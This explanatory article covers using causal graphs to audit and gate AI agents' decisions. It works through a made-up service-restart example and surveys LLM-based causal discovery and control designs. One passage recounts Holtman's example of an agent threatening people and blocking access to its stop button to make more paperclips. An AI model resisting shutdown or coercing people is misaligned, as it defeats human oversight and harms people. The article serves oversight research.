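# Using causal graphs to audit and constrain AI decisions: how the designs work and which assumptions limit them

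## Causal graphs, confounding and the idea of checking an AI's decisions with them

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with no loops, in which each arrow represents the claim that one variable directly affects another. Statisticians use these graphs, mostly in medicine and the social sciences, to work out the effect of an action when they only have records of cases where people took it and cases where they did not. Some AI researchers now want to use the same method to constrain AI systems that act on their own. Before acting, the system would write down a causal graph of the problem, test it against data, calculate the action's effect with analysis tools that people have already approved, and go ahead only if the calculated effect justifies it. People could then read the graph and the calculation and object to either.

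The proposal responds to a gap in the checks that developers already put around AI agents, which are language models that call software tools and so change things in the world. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) lists checks on whether a tool call is well formed, whether policy permits it, where its inputs came from, and what state the system will probably be in afterwards, as well as the model's critique of its own plan when prompted. None of these checks establishes that the action will improve anything. An action can pass them all and still do harm, and past logs can make a harmful action look beneficial.

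### A worked case: whether to restart a service

Suppose an operations agent has to decide whether to restart a web service that has begun to fail. Its logs hold 1,000 earlier incidents, half of them mild and half severe, and record for each one whether operators restarted the service and whether it recovered. (These are made-up numbers, round enough to check by hand.)

| Incidents | Service restarted | Service left alone |
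|---|---|---|
| Mild (500) | 340 of 400 recovered (85%) | 90 of 100 recovered (90%) |
| Severe (500) | 40 of 100 recovered (40%) | 200 of 400 recovered (50%) |
| All (1,000) | 380 of 500 recovered (76%) | 290 of 500 recovered (58%) |

Restarting looks 18 points better across all incidents, but it is 5 points worse among mild incidents and 10 points worse among severe ones. The restarted group did better overall because it contained mostly mild incidents, which usually clear up whatever anyone does. Operators restarted the service in 400 of the 500 mild incidents but only 100 of the 500 severe ones.

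Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives a medical example with 80 patients. Half of those who took a drug recovered, compared with 40% of those who did not, yet among both the men and the women, the recovery rate was 10 percentage points lower with the drug than without it. A naive reader of these figures would advise a doctor to withhold the drug from patients whose sex is known and give it to everyone else. The same reasoning would have the operations agent restart the service only when it has not looked up how severe the incident is.

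### Seeing and doing

The 76% is the recovery rate to expect after hearing that somebody restarted the service, which also implies that the incident was probably mild. But the agent needs the recovery rate that would follow if it restarted the service itself, whatever the severity. Pearl writes the observed rate as P(Y | T), where T is the restart and Y is recovery, and the rate under action as P(Y | do(T)). An intervention, do(T=t), sets T to the value t from outside, as opposed to observing that T has that value.

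To get from one to the other, the agent needs an account of how the entries in the log came about. A structural causal model is such an account: a causal graph together with the equations and chance terms that produce each variable from its direct causes. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* sets out the formal definition, which has four parts: a set of external variables, a set of internal variables, one equation for each internal variable, and a probability distribution over the external ones. For the restart case, with Z for severity, the equations are

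Z = f(U₁)

T = g(Z, U₂)

Y = h(T, Z, U₃)

where the U terms cover everything nobody wrote down, from a failing disk to an operator's mood. The graph follows from the equations: draw an arrow from each internal variable on a right-hand side to the variable on the left. That gives Z → T, Z → Y and T → Y. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, leaves the functions and the chance distributions open, so whoever draws the graph commits only to which variables appear in which equation and to the chance terms being independent of each other. An outside factor that feeds into two equations at once has to go into the graph as a variable of its own, even if nobody has measured it.

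An intervention replaces an equation with a fixed value. For example, do(T = restart) replaces g with "restart" and leaves f and h unchanged. This assumes that the real service responds to a restart in the same way whether an experienced operator or an AI agent orders it.

The formula now takes two lines. In the logs, the probability of any combination of severity, action and outcome is P(z) · P(t | z) · P(y | t, z), with one factor per equation. Deleting the equation for T removes the middle factor. Adding up what remains over the levels of severity gives the adjustment formula:

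P(Y | do(T)) = Σz P(Y | T, z) · P(z)

In words, take the recovery rate at each level of severity and average those rates according to how common each level is among all incidents. Here each level makes up half:

Restart: 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 62.5%

Leave alone: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 70%

So restarting lowers the chance of recovery by 7.5 points. The raw comparison uses the same four recovery rates but weights them by P(z | T) instead of the formula's P(z). Since 80% of the restarted incidents were mild, the raw figure for restarting is 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 76%. For the incidents left alone, it is 0.90 × 0.2 + 0.50 × 0.8 = 58%.

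Pearl also explains why the reversal feels impossible to most people. He proves that if an action raises the chance of an event in every subgroup, it must also raise it in the whole population, provided the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. The same holds for lowering the chance. So if restarting does not affect which incidents are mild, it cannot hurt in both mild and severe incidents and still help overall.

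### Confounders, mediators and colliders

So far severity has been a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome that makes them vary together even if the action does nothing. Suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but the software fills in the severity field ten minutes after the operator's decision, from the error rate at that moment. A restart can then affect the recorded severity. Of the 500 incidents with a restart, 400 were mild ten minutes later, and of the 500 without one, only 100 were. Severity is now a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect, because restarts help by making incidents milder. Comparing only incidents of equal severity would leave out that benefit. If nothing else influences both restarts and recovery, the raw comparison is now correct, and restarting raises the recovery rate by 18 percentage points.

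Given the same thousand log rows, an agent using the confounder graph should leave the service alone, while an agent using the mediator graph should restart it. A longer log would not show which graph is correct because, as Pearl notes, the two structures are observationally equivalent, meaning that each can reproduce any pattern of data that the other can. Asking whoever wrote the logging code would settle the question.

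Pearl shows that adjusting for a variable can introduce bias even if the variable was set before the action, so timing alone doesn't determine which variables to adjust for. Suppose each incident has a priority label, set before anyone acts, which operators never look at. The team on duty influences both the label and how readily people restart the service. The customer's traffic influences both the label and how quickly the service recovers. The log contains neither team nor traffic. The label is a collider, a common effect of two variables, and it causes no bias unless someone adjusts for it. Adjusting for it makes team and traffic associated within each priority level, which creates a spurious association between restarting and recovery. Pearl illustrates this with two independent coins. Once a witness reports that at least one came up tails, finding heads on one proves that the other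 is tails.

The same mistake can get into a log before any analysis begins. Suppose the company had kept only the incidents it thought worth writing up, those where somebody restarted the service or it failed to recover. The only incidents without a restart left in the log would be 210 failures, so restarting would appear to raise the recovery rate from 0% to 76%.

Adjusting for more variables does not guarantee a correct answer. Pearl builds a graph with five extra variables in which adjusting for one more at each step can flip the sign of the association every time, and the correct answer alternates between the pooled and the divided data. The adjustment formula is valid if the variables held fixed meet a condition on the graph that Pearl named the back-door criterion. None of them may be an effect of the action, and together they must block every path between action and outcome that begins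 with an arrow pointing into the action. Severity meets this criterion in the confounder graph but not in the mediator graph.

### The proposed design, step by step

The design would require an AI system to work through this reasoning visibly and in a fixed order before taking any consequential action.

It begins with a draft of the graph, which may come from a language model, a search algorithm, human experts or some mixture. For the restart case, the draft has the three arrows above. Pearl (1995) points out that the substantive assumptions are the missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out an effect while an arrow only allows for one. The strongest assumption in the restart graph is therefore that nothing besides severity influences both the decision to restart and the chance of recovery.

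The next step is to test the graph against data. The restart graph cannot be tested as it stands, because its three variables are all joined to one another and any data would fit it. Suppose the draft also includes the duty roster, with a single arrow from roster to restart. The graph now has a testable implication, a pattern that the data must show if the graph is right. Among incidents with the same severity and action, the roster should have no association with recovery. If the logs contain such an association, something in the graph is wrong.

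The next step is identification, which means showing that the effect can be computed from the available kind of data if the graph is right. If severity was recorded before the decision, the adjustment formula gives the effect. Without a severity column, the agent has only the 76% and the 58%, which are equally compatible with a restart effect of −7.5 percentage points and one of +18. No estimation method could determine from the log which is correct.

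The system makes estimates only after that, using an approved tool, which is a fixed and reviewed procedure that it may call but not alter. Here the tool would return a loss of 7.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 14 points for 1,000 incidents.

The gate compares that result with a rule set in advance, such as requiring even a cautious estimate of the benefit to be above zero. The proposed restart doesn't meet the rule, so the agent doesn't restart the service. If the effect had been impossible to identify, the system would have had to either decline the restart or propose an experiment, such as tossing a coin in each of the next hundred incidents to decide whether to restart.

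Last, the system records the graph, the identification argument, the estimate and the data behind it. In Rovai's version, it must produce this record, called a "causal certificate", before it acts. Keeping records of this general kind need not slow an agent down much. *Auditable Agents* (2026), by researchers at the University of Southern California, reports that checking each action before execution and writing a tamper-evident log entry added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. But the paper also reports 617 security findings across six prominent open-source projects, so tamper-proof logs are further off than one would expect from the speed figure alone.

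### What an overseer hopes to gain

A causal graph gives a reliability engineer who has to answer for the agent's decisions a short list of assumptions to dispute. An ordinary language model gives a paragraph of reasons, and the engineer can only judge whether it sounds right. For example, the engineer may know that operators restart the service only when a senior colleague is around, and that senior colleagues also fix things by other means. The senior colleague's presence is then a common cause of restarts and recoveries that is missing from the graph, and the engineer can point to where it belongs.

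The engineer can also replay the decision. Anyone with the graph, the formula and the thousand rows can redo the calculation and get 62.5% and 70%. If the agent reported something else, it made an error or misreported the result. Replaying cannot reveal a wrong graph, because a calculation from the mediator graph can be reproduced just as exactly, and it favours restarting by 18 points.

The hope that goes furthest beyond present practice is that a system will refuse an action when evidence is missing. A language model will nearly always produce an argument for or against a restart, but the identification step can return "cannot be computed from these data", and the gate can treat that as a no. A readable graph alone does not provide this safeguard. *Causal-Audit* (2026) describes a system in which a language model builds a causal graph for a question, checks individual links with counterfactual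 questions, and weighs competing paths to predict the direction of an effect. It improved on earlier methods across medical, commonsense and open-domain tests. But it performs no formal identification, so an overseer could inspect its graphs and still not know when it should have declined to answer. For the same reason, the paper advises readers to treat its outputs in fields such as healthcare as supporting signals, not conclusions.

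### Where the parts come from

Pearl's 1995 paper supplied the middle steps of the sequence: writing down a graph, identification, and the formula that an estimate has to use. It sets four tasks for the method: state the assumptions, decide whether they suffice to determine the effect, give the formula if they do, and suggest further observations or experiments if they do not. Pearl says outright that the purpose is not to validate the assumptions about the subject matter. Those come from the investigator, who in the paper's main example knows about soil fumigants, eelworms and oats.

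*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) uses the same mathematics for a different purpose. Its design has two diagrams. One describes the real environment, where the agent acts, gathers observations and learns a predictor from them. The other describes a planning world that the designer draws by hand, with the learned predictor as one component. The agent works out the best action in the planning world and then performs it in the real one. The designer can deliberately make the second diagram inaccurate. In Holtman's main example, the real agent has an emergency stop button, but pressing the button in the planning world does not stop the agent. The optimal plan in that world includes no effort to protect the button, because nothing there depends on it directly.

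In *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021), Holtman describes this as wrapping a black-box model in a causal graph so that it gives "specifically incorrect" predictions. This avoids having to find and edit the relevant knowledge inside a neural network. The paper also describes a simpler filter, in which a rule-based program removes illegal actions before the AI system ranks the rest by profit.

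Holtman's graphs differ from the restart graph in what counts as an error. Suppose a model says that the score in a game is the sum of two dice, and a player rolls two ones and writes down 12. If the model is a theory of the game, it is false, but if it is the rules of the game, the player has cheated. Holtman's graphs are rules for building an agent, and the planning world is false by design, so there is nothing to test against data and no effect to identify. A person draws the graph, and the work also includes a form of gating. The design has known holes, because it removes the agent's direct incentive to disable its stop button but can leave an indirect one. In Holtman's example, an agent rewarded for making paperclips finds that threatening people gets more paperclips made, and that the threats work better if it first blocks access to the button.

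*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system, meaning that it has no goals of its own and only estimates probabilities. It has two components. A world model generates causal theories to explain the observations, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. Each theory's weight increases with how well it fits the data and decreases exponentially with its length. To serve as a guardrail for another AI agent, the system estimates the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

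Suppose the confounder graph and the mediator graph are the only two theories in the restart case, and each has a weight of one half. The data fit both equally well, so the weights can only come from the prior. The average effect of restarting is then 0.5 × (−7.5) + 0.5 × 18, a gain of 5.25 points. But there is an even chance that restarting does harm, so a guardrail that tolerates at most a 10% chance of harm would block it. Bengio and colleagues want this caution because a system that settled on the first graph it found would be confident but wrong half the time.

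Of the steps in the sequence, Scientist AI covers drafting, a kind of testing (theories that fit badly lose weight), estimation and the gate, but it has no separate identification step. When the data cannot settle a question, it should give a probability well away from 0 and 1, which an overseer then has to interpret. Its estimates come from a neural network trained to approximate the ideal average, whereas the audited design would use a fixed procedure that someone has reviewed. As of the 2025 paper, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on small, domain-specific theories.

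A later version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a design that people can audit. Ordinary code outside the predictor makes all decisions about what to release. People can inspect the criteria in that code, which can withhold an answer when the predicted risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues also prove that the probability of training yielding a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among predictors with similar training loss, and C is the factor by which training can raise that share. They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because training never rewards the predictor for what happens as a result of its answers. These arguments do not measure either value. LawZero, the nonprofit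 where Bengio leads the research, describes the result in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

The theorem covers hidden goals but not mistakes caused by too little data. A predictor that favoured the mediator graph when the confounder graph was true would be making this kind of mistake. It would predict that the restart is beneficial, even without a hidden goal.

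Of these, Rovai's CIVeX is closest to the full sequence, and Rovai tests it on six families of tasks, one of which is restarting a service. CIVeX takes a graph, checks whether the action's effect is identifiable, estimates that effect, allows or refuses the action and writes the record. It does not learn the graph from data or test it. Its safety guarantee holds only if the graph is correct, and Rovai leaves maintaining such graphs, including monitoring whether they are out of date, to infrastructure outside the paper.

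## Where the graph comes from: language models, algorithms and experts

CIVeX takes its causal graph as given, so the graph must exist before the checks can begin. A language model can draw it from the variable names, an algorithm can infer it from data, or experts on the system can draw it by hand. Most recent systems combine these sources, and researchers disagree about whether a language model should contribute arrows at all.

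### Asking a language model

The older way to get a graph from a language model is to ask it about each pair of variables. In *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) asked "Does X cause Y?" and "Does Y cause X?" for each pair, and had the model explain its reasoning before answering yes or no. The restart case with its duty roster has four variables, so this takes 12 questions. Alarm, a patient-monitoring network often used as a benchmark, has 37 variables and takes 1,332 questions.

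The alternative is to ask for the whole graph at once. Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, give the model a list of variables, sometimes with descriptions and possible values, and ask for all direct causal relationships. For each one, the model outputs a probability that the relationship exists and a confidence level for its direction.

Neither method gives the model any data. From the usual meanings of "restart" and "severity", it will probably infer that severe incidents prompt different decisions from mild ones. But it can't infer from those words that one company's software fills in the severity field ten minutes after the decision, which was enough to reverse the right choice in the earlier example.

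Models also have trouble telling direct causes from indirect ones. The duty roster affects recovery only through restarts, so the correct answer to "Does the roster affect recovery?" is yes, but the graph should have no arrow between the two. Kitson and Constantinou sorted the wrong arrows that models had proposed and found that 31% ran from a cause to an indirect effect, 30% joined variables with a common cause, and only 7% were true arrows drawn backwards.

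Much of the interest in this method dates from 2023, when Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 beat the best statistical methods on several public datasets. But GPT-4 may have memorized some of the test data. Feng and colleagues recount that, in the same study, GPT-4 was given part of the table of Tübingen pairs, a standard collection for testing whether a method can tell cause from effect, and could reproduce 61% of the rest.

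### Recall and the "causal parrots" objection

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models repeat causal facts and do not infer them. A person can learn that altitude affects temperature by taking measurements on many mountains or by reading the Wikipedia article, and a language model learns it the second way. The paper conjectures that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the answer was in its training text and repeating it reduced the training error. This would explain how models seem to get around a theorem that observational data cannot settle causal questions without causal assumptions. The training text already contains those assumptions, written down by people who did the experiments, along with many false ones.

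Their own tests are now mostly of historical interest. On questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 scored 45%, but it scored 100% when the prompt included worked examples, and GPT-4 scored 100% without them. Zečević and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's training data included the questions. Their point about where the knowledge comes from remains more relevant, because even a very capable model that is given only variable names has to rely on its training text.

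Feng and colleagues could measure this dependence because they used OLMo and BLOOM, two models whose training text is public. In OLMo's training text, "smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times and the reverse claim 99 times. The more often a causal statement appeared, the more accurately the models answered questions about it, and frequent reverse claims lowered their confidence in the right answer. To rule out other explanations, the researchers invented 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted each into documents up to 1,000 times, and trained OLMo further on those documents. Accuracy rose with the number of insertions (correlation 0.97).

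Recalling an answer from published text is fine when people have written about the question and the text is right. It is a problem for benchmarks, because the correct graphs have often been in print for decades. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a check that asked a small OpenAI model to recite five networks, given little more than their names. The model reproduced Asia, an eight-variable network about lung disease, almost perfectly, but showed little or no memory of the other four.

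Researchers now try several ways to keep what a language model has memorised from affecting their results. Kitson and Constantinou disguise the variables, so that "asia" becomes "endemic_travel" in a domain called "respiratory_diagnosis". A language model with access to the correct graph wrote these disguises, so they could have contained hints about it, but a later audit found almost no relation between how recognisable a network was and how much it gained from their method. *DMCD* (2026) reports tests of the model's memory, including one with neutral variable names, and finds no evidence that recall drives its results.

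*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) goes further and assembles new random graphs from CauseNet, a large collection of cause-and-effect statements from the web. No model can have memorised a whole graph, though each link in it was written online. The hardest test so far is in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025), which uses four expert-agreed graphs from papers published after the models' training data ended. Methods based on language models scored significantly lower on these graphs than they usually do on the standard benchmarks. The new graphs may be harder, but the drop is consistent with what Feng and colleagues found. An agent that manages a company's own services faces a similarly unfamiliar graph, because few people outside the company have written about those services.

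### Working the graph out from data

A discovery algorithm uses only the data in the columns, not the variable names. PC is one of the oldest such algorithms, and *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) sets out its steps. Suppose the confounder graph for the restart case is true, the roster affects only restarts, and the log is long enough for every independence test to give the correct result. PC then proceeds as follows.

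1. Join every variable to every other with a plain line. Four variables give six lines.
2. Delete the line between any two variables that are independent. Roster and severity are, because whoever wrote the roster did not know which incidents were coming.
3. Test the remaining pairs again while holding one neighbouring variable fixed, then two. Roster and recovery are associated overall, but not among incidents with the same action and the same severity, so that line goes too. Four are left.
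4. Look for colliders. Roster and severity each have a line to restart and none to each other, and they were independent without holding restart fixed. That happens only if both arrows point into restart.
5. Orient whatever follows. PC had to hold restart fixed to separate roster from recovery, so restart cannot be a collider between them, and the arrow must run from restart to recovery. The last line has to run from severity to recovery, since the opposite direction would create a loop.

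PC has now recovered the whole confounder graph. Without the roster, it would return a triangle of lines without arrowheads, which is consistent with both the confounder graph and the mediator graph. This triangle represents a Markov equivalence class, the set of all graphs that imply the same independences.

PC's guarantee applies only to unlimited data. It also assumes that no unmeasured confounder affects any two of the variables, and that the data are faithful, meaning they contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Suppose restarts help, but operators mostly restart the severe incidents, which recover less often. If the two influences happen to cancel, restarts and recovery look unrelated and PC deletes a real arrow. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero under any smooth prior. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*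 (Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues, 2026) explains that this doesn't help much here, because no one can distinguish exact cancellation from near-cancellation using a finite log.

Glymour and colleagues add that such methods generally give no error probabilities for finite samples and no confidence interval for the graph. The approved tool's interval of 1 to 14 points for the restart therefore accounts for chance variation in the recovery rates, but not for the possibility that the graph is wrong.

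Score-based algorithms instead give each candidate graph a mark for how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion,

score = log P(data | graph) − (k/2) · log N

where k is the number of free parameters and N the number of rows. With 1,000 incidents, an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by about 3.5 to be worth including. Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) adds connections for as long as the score rises, then removes them for as long as it rises. It can stop at a graph that no single change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. On the three-column log, the confounder and mediator graphs get the same score, so GES can't choose between them either.

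### Asking people who know the system

Experts can know how the data came about, which a table of numbers does not show. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (Vossler, Ouyang et al., 2026) uses this knowledge to estimate how much hospital time a proposed change would save. An expert reads a patient's records, lists the events from admission to discharge, and draws an arrow wherever one event had to wait for another. For example, if a note records that staff started antibiotics for an infection seen on a scan, the expert draws an arrow from the scan to the antibiotics.

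The method assumes that the expert's graph is correct, and Vossler and colleagues say that nobody can test this. They consider the assumption plausible for operational changes, such as doing a scan sooner, but less plausible for changes to complex treatment.

Drawing thousands of these graphs by hand would take too long, so a language model reads the records instead of an expert. In a study of eleven proposed changes at one hospital, the model's graphs and estimates agreed closely with those of clinicians. This is good evidence that the model can do this work in place of clinicians, but it will probably reproduce any mistaken beliefs they share.

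### Who may put an arrow in the graph

Hybrid methods use a language model's answers to influence an algorithm's result. The answers can act as constraints, which forbid or require certain arrows before the search begins, or as a prior, which raises the scores of graphs that agree with them. Some methods use the model only for arrows that the data cannot determine.

In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to constraints and priors because the theory behind them assumes reliable background knowledge. They also note that the data part of a score grows with the number of rows while the model's bonus does not, so a bonus that decides the result with a hundred incidents could make no difference with a hundred thousand. They also show that researchers can inflate a hybrid method's results by putting correct causal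 relations into the prompt. They would still let a model suggest where to search, as long as a statistical score determines the final graph.

*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2026) argues for a stricter limit. Agents should inspect data, explain assumptions and help people read the results, but never supply arrows, directions, priors or constraints. Once a model's output has entered the search, an arrow in the finished graph may come from the data, from common belief in the training text, from the wording of the prompt or from a hallucination, and nobody can easily tell which. Small changes meant to help can cause the same problem, such as dropping a variable without saying so or orienting an ambiguous line to make the graph easier to read.

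Their online platform, causal-learn+, builds this division into the software. An agent summarises the uploaded data, flags missing values, and proposes preprocessing steps and algorithms. The user accepts or rejects each proposal. Conventional algorithms then run the independence tests, compute the scores, search for a graph and orient its edges, without using a language model. The platform stores the agent's suggestions, the user's choices, the settings and the resulting graph separately, so a reviewer can see who contributed what.

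Zheng and colleagues' demonstration uses a personality questionnaire with 50 statements and close to 20,000 respondents, where the algorithm looks for hidden traits behind the answers. The agent is allowed to remark that one cluster of statements resembles conscientiousness, but not to declare that the hidden variable is conscientiousness or to adjust a threshold until the expected traits appear.

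The paper presents this as a case study and does not measure whether the division of labour produces more accurate graphs. The rule also allows a user to adopt an agent's suggestion as an assumption without checking it, as a busy scientist might. An operations agent that drafts its own graph overnight has no user to ask, so under this rule someone would have to approve the graph's assumptions in advance.

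### What the hybrids have gained

Kitson and Constantinou ran the broadest of the recent comparisons, on 26 published networks with 8 to 70 variables. They combined three discovery algorithms, working from 10,000 rows of data, with three inexpensive language models, and gave the two sources equal weight. They scored the graphs by F1, which balances the share of proposed arrows that are right against the share of true arrows found. A perfect graph scores 1. The language models averaged 0.57, the algorithms 0.66 and the combination 0.76. The combination beat the better of its two sources on 22 of the 26 networks, and its average lead across all 26 was 0.056.

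The algorithms found 80% of the true connections and the language models 60%. But among the connections they found, the language models had the direction right 96% of the time, against 77% for the algorithms. Combining the two gave the right direction in two thirds of the cases where the algorithms had it wrong or left it undetermined.

These scores probably overstate how well the algorithms would do on real data, as Kitson and Constantinou acknowledge, because the data were clean samples generated from the correct graph, with no hidden causes. The language models may also have had an advantage, because specialists drew the reference graphs from their own knowledge or the published literature, and the models were probably trained on much of that literature.

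*CauTion* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model only for pairs of variables on which PC, GES and a third algorithm, CAMML, disagree. When all three agree, their answer is accepted. On Win95pts, a printer-troubleshooting network with 76 variables, the algorithms agreed on 96.6% of the 2,850 pairs and were right about 99.6% of those. That left roughly 100 pairs for the language model.

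To decide how far to trust the model on these, the system first quizzes it on 30 settled pairs. If the model's accuracy is m and the algorithms' estimated accuracy is a, both above one half, the model's share of the vote is

(m − ½)³ / [(m − ½)³ + (a − ½)³]

With m = 0.9 and a = 0.8, the model's share of the vote is 70%. The system calculates one share for whether an arrow exists and another for which way it points.

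Peng and colleagues count errors by structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to reach the correct graph.

| Network (variables) | GES, data only | Best other method using a language model | CauTion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insurance (27) | 22 | 20 | 13 |
| Water (32) | 47 | 42 | 39 |
| Alarm (37) | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Barley (48) | 54 | 57 | 43 |
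| Win95pts (76) | 40 | 69 | 28 |

On Win95pts, it is fairer to compare the 28 errors with the 40 that GES made without a language model than with the 69 the paper highlights. On the three largest networks, GES by itself beat every other method that used a language model, so carelessly adding one to an algorithm can easily make the graph worse.

CauTion also assumes that the model is as reliable on disputed pairs as on settled ones. This seems doubtful, since a variant that let the model decide every disputed pair did worse on Alarm and Win95pts than a plain majority vote among the algorithms.

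In *CausalFusion*, an Amazon paper by Casadei, Bhaduri and colleagues, the language model has much more control. It drafts a graph, receives the results of falsification tests that compare the graph with data, and revises the draft for up to five rounds. On supply-chain data, the best version came within 3 changes of a graph drawn by Amazon's experts, compared with 25 for PC and 22 for LiNGAM, an algorithm that assumes linear effects. On synthetic e-commerce data, the figures were 2, 20 and 15, respectively.

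The supply-chain result is less impressive than it looks. The experts' graph has eight variables and, going by the effects they list, only seven arrows. A graph with no arrows would have scored 7, far better than either algorithm. The score also measures agreement with the experts, who may be wrong.

The test results did not always help either. The best model, Nova Pro, improved from 6 errors to 3 on the supply-chain data, but Nova Premier went from 11 to 17 on the same data and from 5 to 18 on the synthetic data, while reporting confidence of at least 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced an average of 16 different graphs in 20 identical runs on the synthetic data. An agent that varied this much could restart the service on one run and leave it alone on the next, with a graph to justify each decision.

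The measured gains support using language models to determine the direction of arrows more than for anything else. When the data leave a direction open, the knowledge has to come from another source, and Zheng and colleagues would accept it from a person who takes responsibility for it. A method that combines data with a language model could answer part of their objection by recording what each contributed to every arrow. Kitson and Constantinou already calculate separate probabilities for the two before averaging them. An overseer could then see when an arrow rests only on the language model's output and ask someone who knows the system to confirm it.

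### A proof that language models cannot do it

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, offer a mathematical argument against letting a model choose the graph. The task is to read a list of statements about which variables are correlated or independent and judge a causal claim. They prove that the difference between a model's scores for a right and a wrong answer is at most

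B · κ · √(2δ)

where B limits the size of the learned weights, κ limits the scale of the features, and δ measures how different the two cases look to the model. With B = 10 and κ = 1, the largest possible difference is 2 when δ is 0.02 and only 0.2 when δ is 0.0002. In large graphs the competing cases share almost all their text, so δ shrinks towards zero.

The theorem treats the language model as a kernel predictor, which bases its predictions for new cases on a fixed measure of their similarity to old ones. This approximation is reasonable when training barely changes the model's internal features, a condition known as the lazy regime. The theorem does not apply when training changes those features substantially, or when an agent runs PC as a program and reads its output, so "cannot" is too strong for language models in general.

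Roy and Parbhoo's proposed solution is to keep a list of candidate graphs and update their probabilities outside the model, using the model's answers to questions such as "does V₃ change if we set V₁?" They call these questions interventions, but no variable is actually set, and the model answers from the information it already has. The proof assumes that these answers are right more than half the time.

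The paper's main example shows how much this assumes. It compares the chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ with the fork V₁ ← V₂ → V₃. These graphs are Markov equivalent, although the paper says otherwise, so no method can tell them apart using observational data alone. A language model may have learned the answer from its training text if the variables have meaningful names, but the labels V₁, V₂ and V₃ give it no basis for choosing between the graphs.

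This method beats further-trained models by an average of 24% on the paper's new benchmark, but the benchmark is also a weak test. The correct answer to every question is no, so a program that always answered no would get full marks.

### Choosing the variables

Nearly all these methods begin with a list of variables that someone else has chosen. CausalFusion's prompt includes an instruction that the model must not add any. Vossler and colleagues' method is a partial exception because an expert or model picks the events from each patient's notes, but that list then stays fixed during the analysis.

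*Discovering Agents* (2022) gives algorithms for finding causal structure in systems that contain agents, but states that they do not choose the variables. It lists some requirements for the variables: it should be clear how to measure and intervene on each one, its values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) discusses further considerations, but concludes that they usually don't single out one choice of variables.

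The intervention requirement is the hardest to meet. Soares and colleagues note that causal discovery typically assumes a well-defined intervention on every variable, an assumption that is hard to defend in many applications. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) gives the example of total cholesterol, which combines LDL and HDL. The two affect heart disease differently, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which one rises.

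Averages can make the direction of an arrow ambiguous, as *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) shows with a four-variable example. In a company with two shops, advertising might drive sales in the first, while sales determine the advertising budget in the second. Average advertising then affects average sales if head office can change only the first shop's advertising, but the arrow reverses if it can change only the second shop's sales.

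The restart log has this problem too if its "restarted" column covers both restarting one server and restarting all of them. The 85% and 40% recovery rates then describe whatever mixture of the two the operators used. An agent that always restarts every server would be taking a different action from the one in the log. The independence tests, the adjustment formula and the gate would not reveal this, because they all use the combined column.

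## Testing a causal graph against data

Data can count against a causal graph only by conflicting with its testable implications. Most of these implications are that two variables are independent among cases with the same values of certain other variables.

### Reading independences off the graph

The rule for finding these independences is d-separation, which Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) describe in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Holding a variable fixed blocks every path that runs through it, unless the variable is a collider on that path. A collider blocks the path unless it or any of its effects is held fixed. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent.

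Under this rule, no log could be evidence against the original restart graph, because an arrow joins every pair of its variables. A single arrow has no variable in the middle to hold fixed, so nothing can block it.

Adding the duty roster, which directly affects only the decision to restart, creates two paths from roster to recovery. Holding restart fixed blocks the first, roster → restart → recovery. But restart is a collider on the second, roster → restart ← severity → recovery, so holding it fixed opens that path, and the analyst must also hold severity fixed to close it. The graph therefore implies independence between roster and recovery only among incidents with the same action and severity. It also implies that roster and severity are independent overall, because both paths between them contain a collider.

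With these two implications, the log can distinguish situations that looked identical in three columns.

| What is true | Roster and severity, all incidents | Roster and recovery, same action and severity |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder graph | Independent | Independent |
| Mediator graph | Associated | Independent |
| Confounder graph plus a hidden cause of restart and recovery | Independent | Associated |

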